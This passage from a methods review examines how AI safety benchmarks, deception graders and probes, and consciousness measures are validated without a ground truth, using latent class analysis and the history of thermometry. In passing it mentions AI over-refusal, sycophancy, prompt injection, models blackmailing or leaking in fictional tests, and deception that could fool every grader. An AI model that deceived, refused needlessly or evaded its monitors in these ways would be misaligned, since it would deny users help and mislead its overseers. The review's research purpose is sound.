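Eight benchmarks were dropped because their rankings were uninformative. On four, the best model barely beat the median one, and on the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. One benchmark's prompt asked for a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong. This is an example of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

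Desai and colleagues then compared how the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same capability generally agreed. Benchmarks for the same safety concept agreed much less, with an average rank correlation 0.29 lower, and many pairs of tests for refusal, bias or safety detection had correlations near or below zero. The gap grew from 0.21 among models released before October 2024 to 0.38 among later ones.

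The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since benchmarks for different capabilities, excluding summarization, agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. This is plenty of convergent evidence but almost no discriminant evidence, so a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is not good evidence of reasoning as distinct from knowledge.

Rankings ignore how models did on individual questions, so the researchers also used item response theory on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty:

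probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 1 higher has a 73% chance. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one version with a single ability per model and another that gave each model a separate ability for each benchmark, then tested both on answers they had held back. If two benchmarks measure different things, the version with separate abilities should predict those answers better.

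| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUROC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on these, with an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues count this as a success, because over-refusal benchmarks exist to measure what refusal benchmarks miss. The negative correlation also suggests that both kinds of score depend heavily on a general readiness to refuse, because a model that reliably told harmful requests from harmless ones would do well on both.

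Shared format had a large effect on the bias benchmarks. If these benchmarks measure bias against particular groups, two tests of gender bias should agree more than one benchmark's gender and race scores do. Instead, the gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more, by an average of 0.72.

Desai and colleagues found a similar effect of scoring format when they compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI grader predicted their agreement much better than whether they measured the same concept. This evidence is weaker than it looks because AI graders scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the comparison could barely separate format from concept. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal benchmarks. Replacing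 the default AI grader with another changed the main results very little, though two graders can share errors.

### Safety scores that track something else

A test can end up measuring the wrong thing. The bias benchmark BBQ-accuracy, for example, produces rankings that resemble those of reasoning tests. On average, its correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 stronger than its correlation with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One of its questions reads roughly: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that the passage does not say. A model could answer "John" because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

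Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict whether a person of a given age, race, gender and education earns more than $50,000 a year. Models score worse if their answers differ between groups. This may penalise models that have learned more about real inequality, which would explain why scores on this benchmark are negatively correlated with scores on knowledge tests.

In 1936, psychologists found that three parts of a well-known test of social intelligence correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary intelligence test. Campbell and Fiske regard the social intelligence test as the classic example of a test that failed because it correlated too highly with a test of something else.

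*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that many AI safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. Its title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Desai and colleagues' results partly support the paper's finding. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with tests of other safety concepts, but the average difference between the correlations was only 0.04.

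### Safety benchmarks for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that can act, for instance by sending emails or running code. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance, though with so few models the difference could easily be luck.

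Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing between models could use one agent safety benchmark in place of another. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on each of four benchmarks, three of which had scores for the same 18 models. R-Judge has a model read records of agents' actions and decide which are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Higher scores indicate greater safety.

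| Model | R-Judge, harmless records cleared | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. Incompetence may have helped it on AgentHarm, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks test different behaviour, so disagreement does not make any of them invalid. But if a developer picks a model by its safety score, the choice depends on which benchmark produced the score.

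R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, which is higher than that of 5 of the 21 models with usable results, even though those 5 could distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some degree. The choice of score also affects whether R-Judge appears to track capability. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records cleared.

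Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. Across seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores seemed to trade off, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of those 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The strongest agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate test that tries to trick models into answering forbidden requests. After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests and both used graders from OpenAI, so the format might explain some of the agreement. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the official AgentHarm score with a Gemini grader's refusal ratings, the correlation fell only to 0.67. AgentHarm had almost no relation (0.13) to whether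 models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios. These figures are decent evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to help with harm, but poor evidence that it measures safety in general.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

An easier way to measure a model's tendencies is to ask it. Earlier studies gave models personality tests written for people and found that the answers predicted behaviour poorly, perhaps because human traits don't fit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids this possible mismatch by using 300 new questions about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times.

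The answers were highly consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had three AI judges rate them for the same traits. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies.

| Trait | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
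| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings cannot account for the low correlations in the first column. Guardedness, which covers caution and refusals, had the most reliable ratings, at 0.62. A perfect questionnaire could have correlated with those ratings at about 0.78, but this one correlated at −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it far below average for guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity is the possible exception, since correcting for unreliability raises its correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. However, with only 25 models, the interval for the uncorrected correlation includes zero.

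Even the format of the questions affected how the models ranked. Some questions asked directly about a tendency, and others offered a choice of actions in a short scenario. Both formats were meant to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07).

The results for responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, should worry anyone who checks AI measures only against other AI measures. The questionnaire's correlation with AI judges' ratings was 0.53, and a developer who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the questionnaire worked. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.18, and length and formatting did not explain the difference. Contreras reasonably calls the result suggestive, because the data do not rule out that the questionnaire, the judges and the people all reflect one common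 trait.

Self-report sometimes predicts outcomes better than behavioural measures. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted French students' school and behavioural outcomes better than a behavioural task, and that teachers' questionnaires did best. It cites the explanation that questionnaires capture what people typically do, while a task captures their best performance on one occasion. This explanation does not help much here, because Contreras's raters judged ordinary replies to everyday requests.

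### A bad test or a construct with several parts

Weak agreement between tests does not necessarily mean that any of them is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health. The signs need not correlate for the total to be useful. If deception is similar, tests of its different parts could disagree and all be valid. The same may be true of measures of evaluation awareness, which also correlate only weakly with one another.

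Measures can also disagree because they test under different conditions. *DecepEval* (2026) compares nine models on the same kinds of professional task with and without an inducement to deceive. Some models that seldom deceived without the inducement did so much more often with it, enough to reverse rankings. Two tests that differ only in how much pressure they apply could therefore disagree even though each is right about its own conditions. Marsh and colleagues note that what one researcher treats as a method effect may be what another wants to study. In their data on students' interest and confidence in five school subjects, a difference between physics and biology is a fact about the student, not an error.

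Deception tests that disagree may be measuring different parts of deception, but a developer can offer that explanation after any disagreement. Like the revised theories Cronbach and Meehl discuss, it needs new data, such as the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose the proposed parts are outright lies and misleading omissions. If these are real parts, a grader's and a probe's scores for lies should correlate well, say at 0.60, and so should their scores for omissions, even if lies and omissions correlate at only 0.10. If the grader and the probe also correlate at only 0.10 on lies, splitting the construct has not explained their disagreement.

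*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that, in the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, probe scores for some types of deception had near-zero or negative correlations with each other. We would expect this result if the types are separate, but also if some of the probes don't work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring each type with a different method as well.

Experiments that change one part of a construct and leave the others alone are more convincing. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) covers three behaviors: agreeing with users who are wrong, agreeing with users who are right, and praising users excessively. By adjusting a model's internal activity, researchers could strengthen or weaken each behavior separately. This is good evidence that a test of excessive praise and a test of false agreement can disagree without either being faulty. *Dissociating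 the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) looks for subtypes within false agreement.

Researchers who find that a construct really has separate parts still have to decide whether to add them into a single score. Doctors can check a sum like the Apgar score against what later happens to the babies. Researchers studying deception have no comparable outcome for deciding how many misleading omissions should count as much as one lie, so it is usually better for them to report the parts separately.

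## Estimating error rates without a reference standard

Correlations show how closely measures agree, but a doctor or an AI evaluator also needs to know how often each measure is wrong. Even in medicine, about a third of articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard, according to a finding cited in a 1988 review by Walter and Irwig.

Latent class analysis is the usual statistical method. An analyst treats each case's true status as unknown (the "latent class") and estimates the prevalence (the share of cases that are truly positive) and the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree.

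The classical version assumes conditional independence, meaning that tests make their errors independently once the true status is fixed. For example, if two graders check transcripts for deception, one grader missing a deceptive transcript must not make the other more likely to miss it. Any agreement beyond chance then comes from the true status, which is why agreement can be used to estimate accuracy.

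### Counting unknowns

Two yes-or-no tests have four possible pairs of results. The frequencies of these pairs must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Many different combinations of these values will fit the data equally well.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using two populations with different prevalences, which gives six independent frequencies. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns. The second population helps because most disagreements between the tests come from false alarms where the disease is rare, while more of them come from missed cases where it is common.

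Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from an American school district and a sanatorium. The estimated prevalence was 3% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium, and the tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is close, although the confirmed patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. It is also a little surprising, because both were skin tests, and Hui and Walter expected errors to be independent when tests had unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

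Error rates can differ between populations. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI graders that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest records but only 18% to 48% in the longest.

### Three graders, worked through

A third test makes a second population unnecessary, because three tests give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. Suppose that 1,000 of 5,000 transcripts are deceptive. Grader A has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, B has 80% for both, and C has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. If their errors are independent, they will produce these results:

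| Flagged by | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 504 | 8 | 512 |
| A and B | 216 | 72 | 288 |
| A and C | 126 | 32 | 158 |
| B and C | 56 | 72 | 128 |
| A only | 54 | 288 | 342 |
| B only | 24 | 648 | 672 |
| C only | 14 | 288 | 302 |
| Nobody | 6 | 2,592 | 2,598 |

The analyst sees only the totals. A flags 26% of the transcripts, B 32% and C 22%. A and B flag the same transcript in 16% of cases. That share would be 0.26 × 0.32 = 8.32% if their verdicts were unrelated, so their excess agreement is 0.16 − 0.0832 = 0.0768. The excess agreement is also 0.0768 for A and C, and 0.0576 for B and C.

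Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas that turn such figures directly into estimates. The first step compares the three-way association with the pairwise ones. Writing p for the share of transcripts that the named graders all flag, and e for excess agreement:

V = (p_ABC − p_AB·p_C − p_AC·p_B − p_BC·p_A + 2·p_A·p_B·p_C) / √(e_AB·e_AC·e_BC)

Here V = 0.027648/0.018432 = 1.5. The prevalence is then

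½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)) = 0.5 ± 0.3

which gives 20% or 80%. Taking 20%, the formulas for grader A are:

sensitivity = p_A + √(e_AB·e_AC/e_BC) × √(0.8/0.2) = 0.26 + 0.32 × 2 = 0.90

false-alarm rate = p_A − √(e_AB·e_AC/e_BC) × √(0.2/0.8) = 0.26 − 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.10

The same steps recover the correct figures for B and C without anyone labelling a transcript. With real data, chance variation would make the estimates less exact.

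The 80% solution fits the totals equally well. It swaps the labels "deceptive" and "honest", so that A detects only 10% of deceptive transcripts and flags 90% of honest ones. To rule it out, the analyst must assume that the graders do better than chance, meaning that they flag deceptive transcripts more often than honest ones. This is usually reasonable, but if skilful deception made transcripts look more honest than average to all the graders, the analyst would choose the wrong solution and could not detect the mistake from the totals.

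The analysis also estimates the probability that each transcript is deceptive. When B and C flag a transcript and A does not, the estimate is only 56/128, or 44%, because A is the most accurate grader. A majority vote would label the same transcript deceptive.

### When tests share their errors

Suppose that half of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and that two graders are each right 70% of the time, but one copies the other. Both flag the same 350 deceptive and 150 honest transcripts. They agree on all 1,000 and are wrong about 300. Independent graders who made mistakes would sometimes disagree, so an analyst who assumes independence and better-than-chance grading has to conclude that both are perfect.

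Adding a third, independent grader who is also right 70% of the time does not help. This grader agrees with the copied verdict on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of transcripts. The analyst still estimates the first two graders' accuracy at 100% and now estimates the third's at 58%, so the only independent grader looks the least accurate.

Pepe and Janes found a less extreme version of this in results from three hearing tests on 666 people. They also had a gold standard, which they did not use in the analysis.

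| | Estimated sensitivity | True sensitivity | Estimated specificity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% |
| Test 2 | 76% | 63% | 87% | 64% |
| Test 3 | 90% | 75% | 69% | 46% |

All six estimates were too high. For the 207 people who were positive on all three tests, the estimated probability of hearing impairment was 99%, but only 63% of them were impaired. Estimating the seven unknowns used all seven frequencies, which left no information to test the independence assumption. The researchers could detect the errors only because they had the gold standard.

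Tests can share errors without any copying. If a condition comes in degrees, all the tests may detect severe cases and miss mild ones. This is an obvious worry for consciousness and deception, which may come in degrees, while the model allows only two classes.

### What it costs to allow for dependence

An analyst can add a term for each pair of tests that might err together. But there may be one such term among the true cases and another among the non-cases, and the number of unknowns grows quickly:

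| Tests in one population | Independent frequencies | Unknowns with independent errors | Unknowns if any pair may be dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data give no unique estimate when unknowns outnumber frequencies. Having as many frequencies as unknowns is not always enough. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) studied repeated ratings of the same item by one AI model. If the ratings are independent, three per item are enough to estimate the prevalence and both error rates. Estimating the correlation between ratings adds a fourth unknown. Four ratings supply four frequencies, but in some cases two different sets of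 estimates still fit, so researchers need five ratings.

Researchers can reduce the number of unknowns by deciding in advance which tests have correlated errors. For example, two antibody tests for the same infection probably both miss patients who produce few antibodies. Another option is a latent trait model, in which one hidden quantity, such as disease severity, affects several tests. This model needs fewer terms but cannot represent every pattern of dependence.

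Simulations suggest that the data often can't show which tests are linked. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated about half a million data sets with four tests, two of which shared errors among diseased patients. They fitted the independence model and looked for pairs of tests whose correlation it didn't account for. This common check identified the right pair 12% of the time and wrongly implicated the other two tests 65% of the time. The linked tests' extra agreement probably makes them look more accurate in the fitted model, which then defines the disease largely by their results and can't account for the agreement between the other two.

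The size of the bias depends on how strong the dependence is. In those simulations, the linked tests had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9 among diseased patients, and the median overestimate of their sensitivity was 9 percentage points. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) looked at dependence caused by a third factor that affects both tests, and found that the bias was generally small even when that factor had a moderate effect.

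In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that including the correct links greatly improved the estimates. When they included every possible link and used a statistical penalty to shrink the unnecessary ones towards zero, the results were reasonable if the dependence was confined to one class. With more complex patterns, the calculation often failed to converge. Knowing how the tests work is therefore still the best guide to which links to include, but AI developers seldom know that much about why their graders make mistakes.

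### Many annotators and correlated AI graders

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, extended the approach to several observers and more than two categories. They applied it to patient records, and AI researchers now use it to combine labels from many annotators. The calculation can start from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. As it does so, it gives more weight to labels from reliable annotators. But if most annotators share a mistake, the first guess contains it, and those who avoided it look less reliable.

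AI graders share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, r, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent graders:

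n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, the error rate on those items would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another data set.

Some items may be hard for everyone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports 38 items in one data set that all 32 graders got wrong, and notes that variation in difficulty could produce such clusters. Kohli allowed for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, and found that it explained little of the shortfall in accuracy. This does not rule out difficulty as the cause, because an item can be easy for people and hard for models. The cause hardly matters for latent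 class analysis, since variation in difficulty also violates conditional independence.

Using graders from different companies does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy at choosing the better of two answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent graders. Mixing six leading models with five weaker ones raised that number to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the first three models. Greater independence therefore does not always justify adding less accurate graders.

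Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. In Zhang and Martinez's data, ten ratings by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the main benchmark. An analysis that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the dependence between graders instead, with a term for how strongly each pair tends to vote together. In one constructed example, two of three graders usually agree, but on one item they split and the third votes "yes". Even with the correct error rates for each grader, a model that assumes independence puts the probability of "yes" at 97%. The true probability is 4%, because this pattern of votes is far rarer when the answer is "yes" than when it is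 "no". On three real tasks with six AI graders, the new method was right on 68% to 90% of items, compared with 61% to 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The researchers needed labelled items to confirm these gains.

The same is true of the error correlations that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues report, which they calculated from items with known answers. Ameur and colleagues show that one cannot tell from three graders' verdicts how much their errors depend on one another, so any limit on the dependence must come from outside evidence. In one simulated example, a model that assumed independent errors estimated a success rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for the right amount of dependence gave a range from 41% to 60%. They recommend having people check a random sample of cases, which kept the average error below one percentage point in a related simulation.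 This is good advice for finding out whether an agent finished a task, but it is much less useful for deceptive intent, because a person reading the transcript can also misjudge intent.

### What the latent class is

Even when the errors are independent, the analysis does not establish what the two classes are. Pepe and Janes object that a test's sensitivity to a disease is not well defined if nobody has defined the disease. The latent class is whatever best accounts for the tests' agreement, and an analyst who calls it "deception" is adding an interpretation. If three graders all react to evasive language, this method effect can become part of the supposed true status, and the class may consist of evasive transcripts. A grader's estimated sensitivity of 90% would then mean that it flags 90% of evasive transcripts, including those in which a model is honestly unsure.

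Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang address part of this problem in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*. They point out that tests based on different biological phenomena measure different hidden variables, which reflect the disease. Their model gives each phenomenon its own variable, so agreement between two antibody tests, for example, is direct evidence of antibodies and only indirect evidence of the disease. The researcher still has to know which tests measure the same phenomenon, and the top-level class, which is meant to represent the disease, could still reflect something else the phenomena share.

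This limits the method's use for vegetative patients with high PCI scores, because the estimated number who are conscious depends on PCI's specificity, which is unknown. Combining PCI with measures of brain metabolism and resting EEG would give an estimate of that specificity, but all three might mainly reflect how much of the cortex still works. The estimate would then be the share of patients without a working cortex who score low on PCI, and it could be close to 100% even if many patients with a working cortex were unconscious.

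## Circular validation and how to limit it

Statistics alone cannot show what several agreeing tests are responding to. Eighteenth-century students of heat faced a similar problem because they had several kinds of thermometer but no true temperatures to check them against. They still arrived at a quantity that nobody now doubts. Cronbach and Meehl summarized this history in a few sentences. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang's longer account in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) suggests that researchers overcame this circularity more slowly and less completely.

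### Thermometers without true temperatures

A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of mercury. Converting that length into a temperature requires a law describing how mercury expands as it warms, but testing that law requires a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, gives figures that show how much the choice of liquid mattered. If each thermometer is marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and the distance between the marks is divided evenly, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26 when the mercury thermometer reads 50.

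Even the two fixed points were hard to establish. In 1776 the boiling points marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo's essay on Chang's book. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. People made the fixed point stable by learning to use steam at a set pressure in a suitable vessel, which turned out to be a more reliable standard than the boiling water.

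De Luc also tried to find out which liquid expands evenly. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated how warm the mixture should be. Where the calculation gave 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Testing these theories against the mixtures' real temperatures would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate, which was what De Luc was trying to identify.

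In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied something that ought not to matter, such as the glass or the density of the air inside. This let him make progress without trying to show that any thermometer gave the true temperature.

| Thermometers compared | Largest disagreement | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
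| Mercury in two kinds of glass | 6.5°C | About 350°C |
| Air at two densities | 0.3°C | About 340°C |
| Air and a different gas | 3.0°C | About 320°C |

This test needs very little theory. It assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature. Passing the test proves much less than failing it. According to NYU's notes on high temperatures, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly, and he compared air thermometers only up to about 340°C. If the other gas (last row of the table) had also given consistent readings at every density, Regnault would have had two consistent scales and no way to choose between them.

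A circular step does less harm when the result depends little on it. Regnault, for example, used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result.

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. Researchers use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, which they can use to correct the first. For example, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury contracts regularly down to its freezing point in order to measure that point. Claude Pouillet later measured it with an air thermometer, an electrical thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and the results converged at around −40°C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, first defined an absolute scale from a theory of heat engines, then revised it when James Joule's work on energy undermined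 part of that theory. Nobody had a true value at the start, but the instruments could have disagreed at each step.

### What consciousness research may lack

Consciousness researchers can partly apply Regnault's test. For instance, they can aim the magnetic pulse at different brain areas and see whether the perturbational complexity index (PCI) stays the same. But Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath, whereas a brain-injured patient's responsiveness fluctuates over hours. A researcher who gets different results in the morning and the afternoon could attribute the difference to either the test or a change in the patient.

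It is harder to establish what the measures are converging on. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, argues that iteration worked for temperature because there was one property to find. Several properties are closely related to consciousness, including the availability of information for thought and report, self-monitoring, and perceptual processing. Which of them researchers end up measuring may therefore depend on where they start.

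McKilliam's illustration, taken from Chang, is Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses the horizontal axis. The method starts with a guess x, replaces it with x − f(x)/f′(x), where f′ is the slope, and repeats. For f(x) = x² − 4, a first guess of 1 leads to 2.5, then 2.05, then 2.0006. A first guess of −1 leads to −2.5, −2.05 and −2.0006. Both sequences converge, but on different answers. Similarly, researchers who give most weight to reports might converge on availability for thought, while those who give most weight to forced-choice performance might converge on perceptual processing. This is more worrying than noisy instruments, because each group would see its own measures becoming more consistent.

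### Four ways to go in a circle

A validation can become circular through its labels, its theory, its cutoff or its definition of the construct. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which of these is causing the circularity.

Labels are circular when they come from the procedure that the new measure is supposed to improve on. *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* (Adama and Bogdan, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of brain recordings from patients in comas or with other disorders of consciousness. In 18 of them, the researchers treated bedside scales as the truth, and only 2 of those 18 included any check against later outcomes. The other 12 studies used outcomes such as awakening, measured months later. A computer model trained on bedside labels learns the examiners' mistakes along with their correct diagnoses, and reproducing those mistakes raises its measured accuracy.

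Adama and Bogdan put the rate of misdiagnosis at about 40%, counting patients whom clinicians had called vegetative by consensus but who then showed signs of awareness on a structured examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Many of the reviewed studies took their labels from that scale, so their labels are probably wrong less often. How much less often is unknown, because finding out would require knowing which patients were conscious.

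Validation can become circular when a theory shapes the design of a measure and people then count the measure's success as support for the theory. The obvious example is PCI, which shares a starting idea with integrated information theory (IIT). PCI's success in separating waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia therefore looks like support for IIT. People may in turn cite IIT to explain why PCI should work in a patient who cannot report anything.

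Part of this reasoning is sound. The people in the benchmark said whether they had been conscious, and IIT had no part in their answers. PCI could have failed and did not. The question is how much of the credit belongs to IIT, and that depends on what other theories would have led one to expect:

odds on IIT afterwards = odds before × (probability of the result under IIT / probability under the rival)

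If PCI's success had a probability of 0.9 under IIT and 0.6 under workspace theory, it would multiply the odds of IIT over workspace theory by 1.5. If the probability were 0.9 under both, the odds would not change. Many theories associate consciousness with widespread and varied brain activity, so the true ratio of these probabilities is probably close to 1. The reasoning becomes circular only with patients whose status is unknown. If a researcher decides that a high-scoring vegetative patient is conscious because IIT implies it, that patient cannot count as further evidence for IIT.

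Cutoffs become circular when researchers tune them on the cases they use for testing, as happened with PCI's benchmark. The temptation to do this grows with the number of things they can adjust. Suppose a researcher has 20 patients, half of them conscious, and tries 50 measures that are no better than coin tosses. Each measure has about a 2% chance of being right on 15 or more patients, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of the 50 will be. Adama and Bogdan found that 16 of the 30 studies they examined had fewer than 50 patients and 25 had no validation on outside data. In one of these studies, Dong and colleagues combined seven classifiers and more than 50 features of the recordings to sort 56 patients. They reported an accuracy of about 93%, but the design makes it hard to tell whether that accuracy is real.

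Researchers can also redefine the construct to fit the test. In one widely used test, patients hear sounds that occasionally break a pattern established by many repetitions. Some researchers regard the brain's response to such a break as a specific sign of consciousness, though not a sensitive one. In one study in the review, researchers detected it in 14% of vegetative patients, 31% of minimally conscious patients and 52% of conscious patients. Another team then found it in 10 of 24 patients in a coma. Researchers could conclude that the response isn't specific to consciousness, or they could keep the test and say that the ten were conscious in some sense or had kept a capacity for consciousness, which is close to what Casarotto and colleagues suggested about high PCI scores in vegetative patients.

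Redefining a construct is sometimes right. Kelvin changed what "temperature" meant, and this improved physics, but physicists had to connect the new scale to real gas thermometers through further experiments that could have failed. If a researcher changes the construct from "consciousness" to "capacity for consciousness" and makes no new prediction, no result can count against the test.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

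Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than careless practice. They describe an experiment as producing a set of data, o, with two parts. From data about the inside of the system, such as brain recordings, a theory predicts an experience. From reports or behaviour, the experimenter infers one. The theory fails if the inferred experience is not among those it predicted:

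inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

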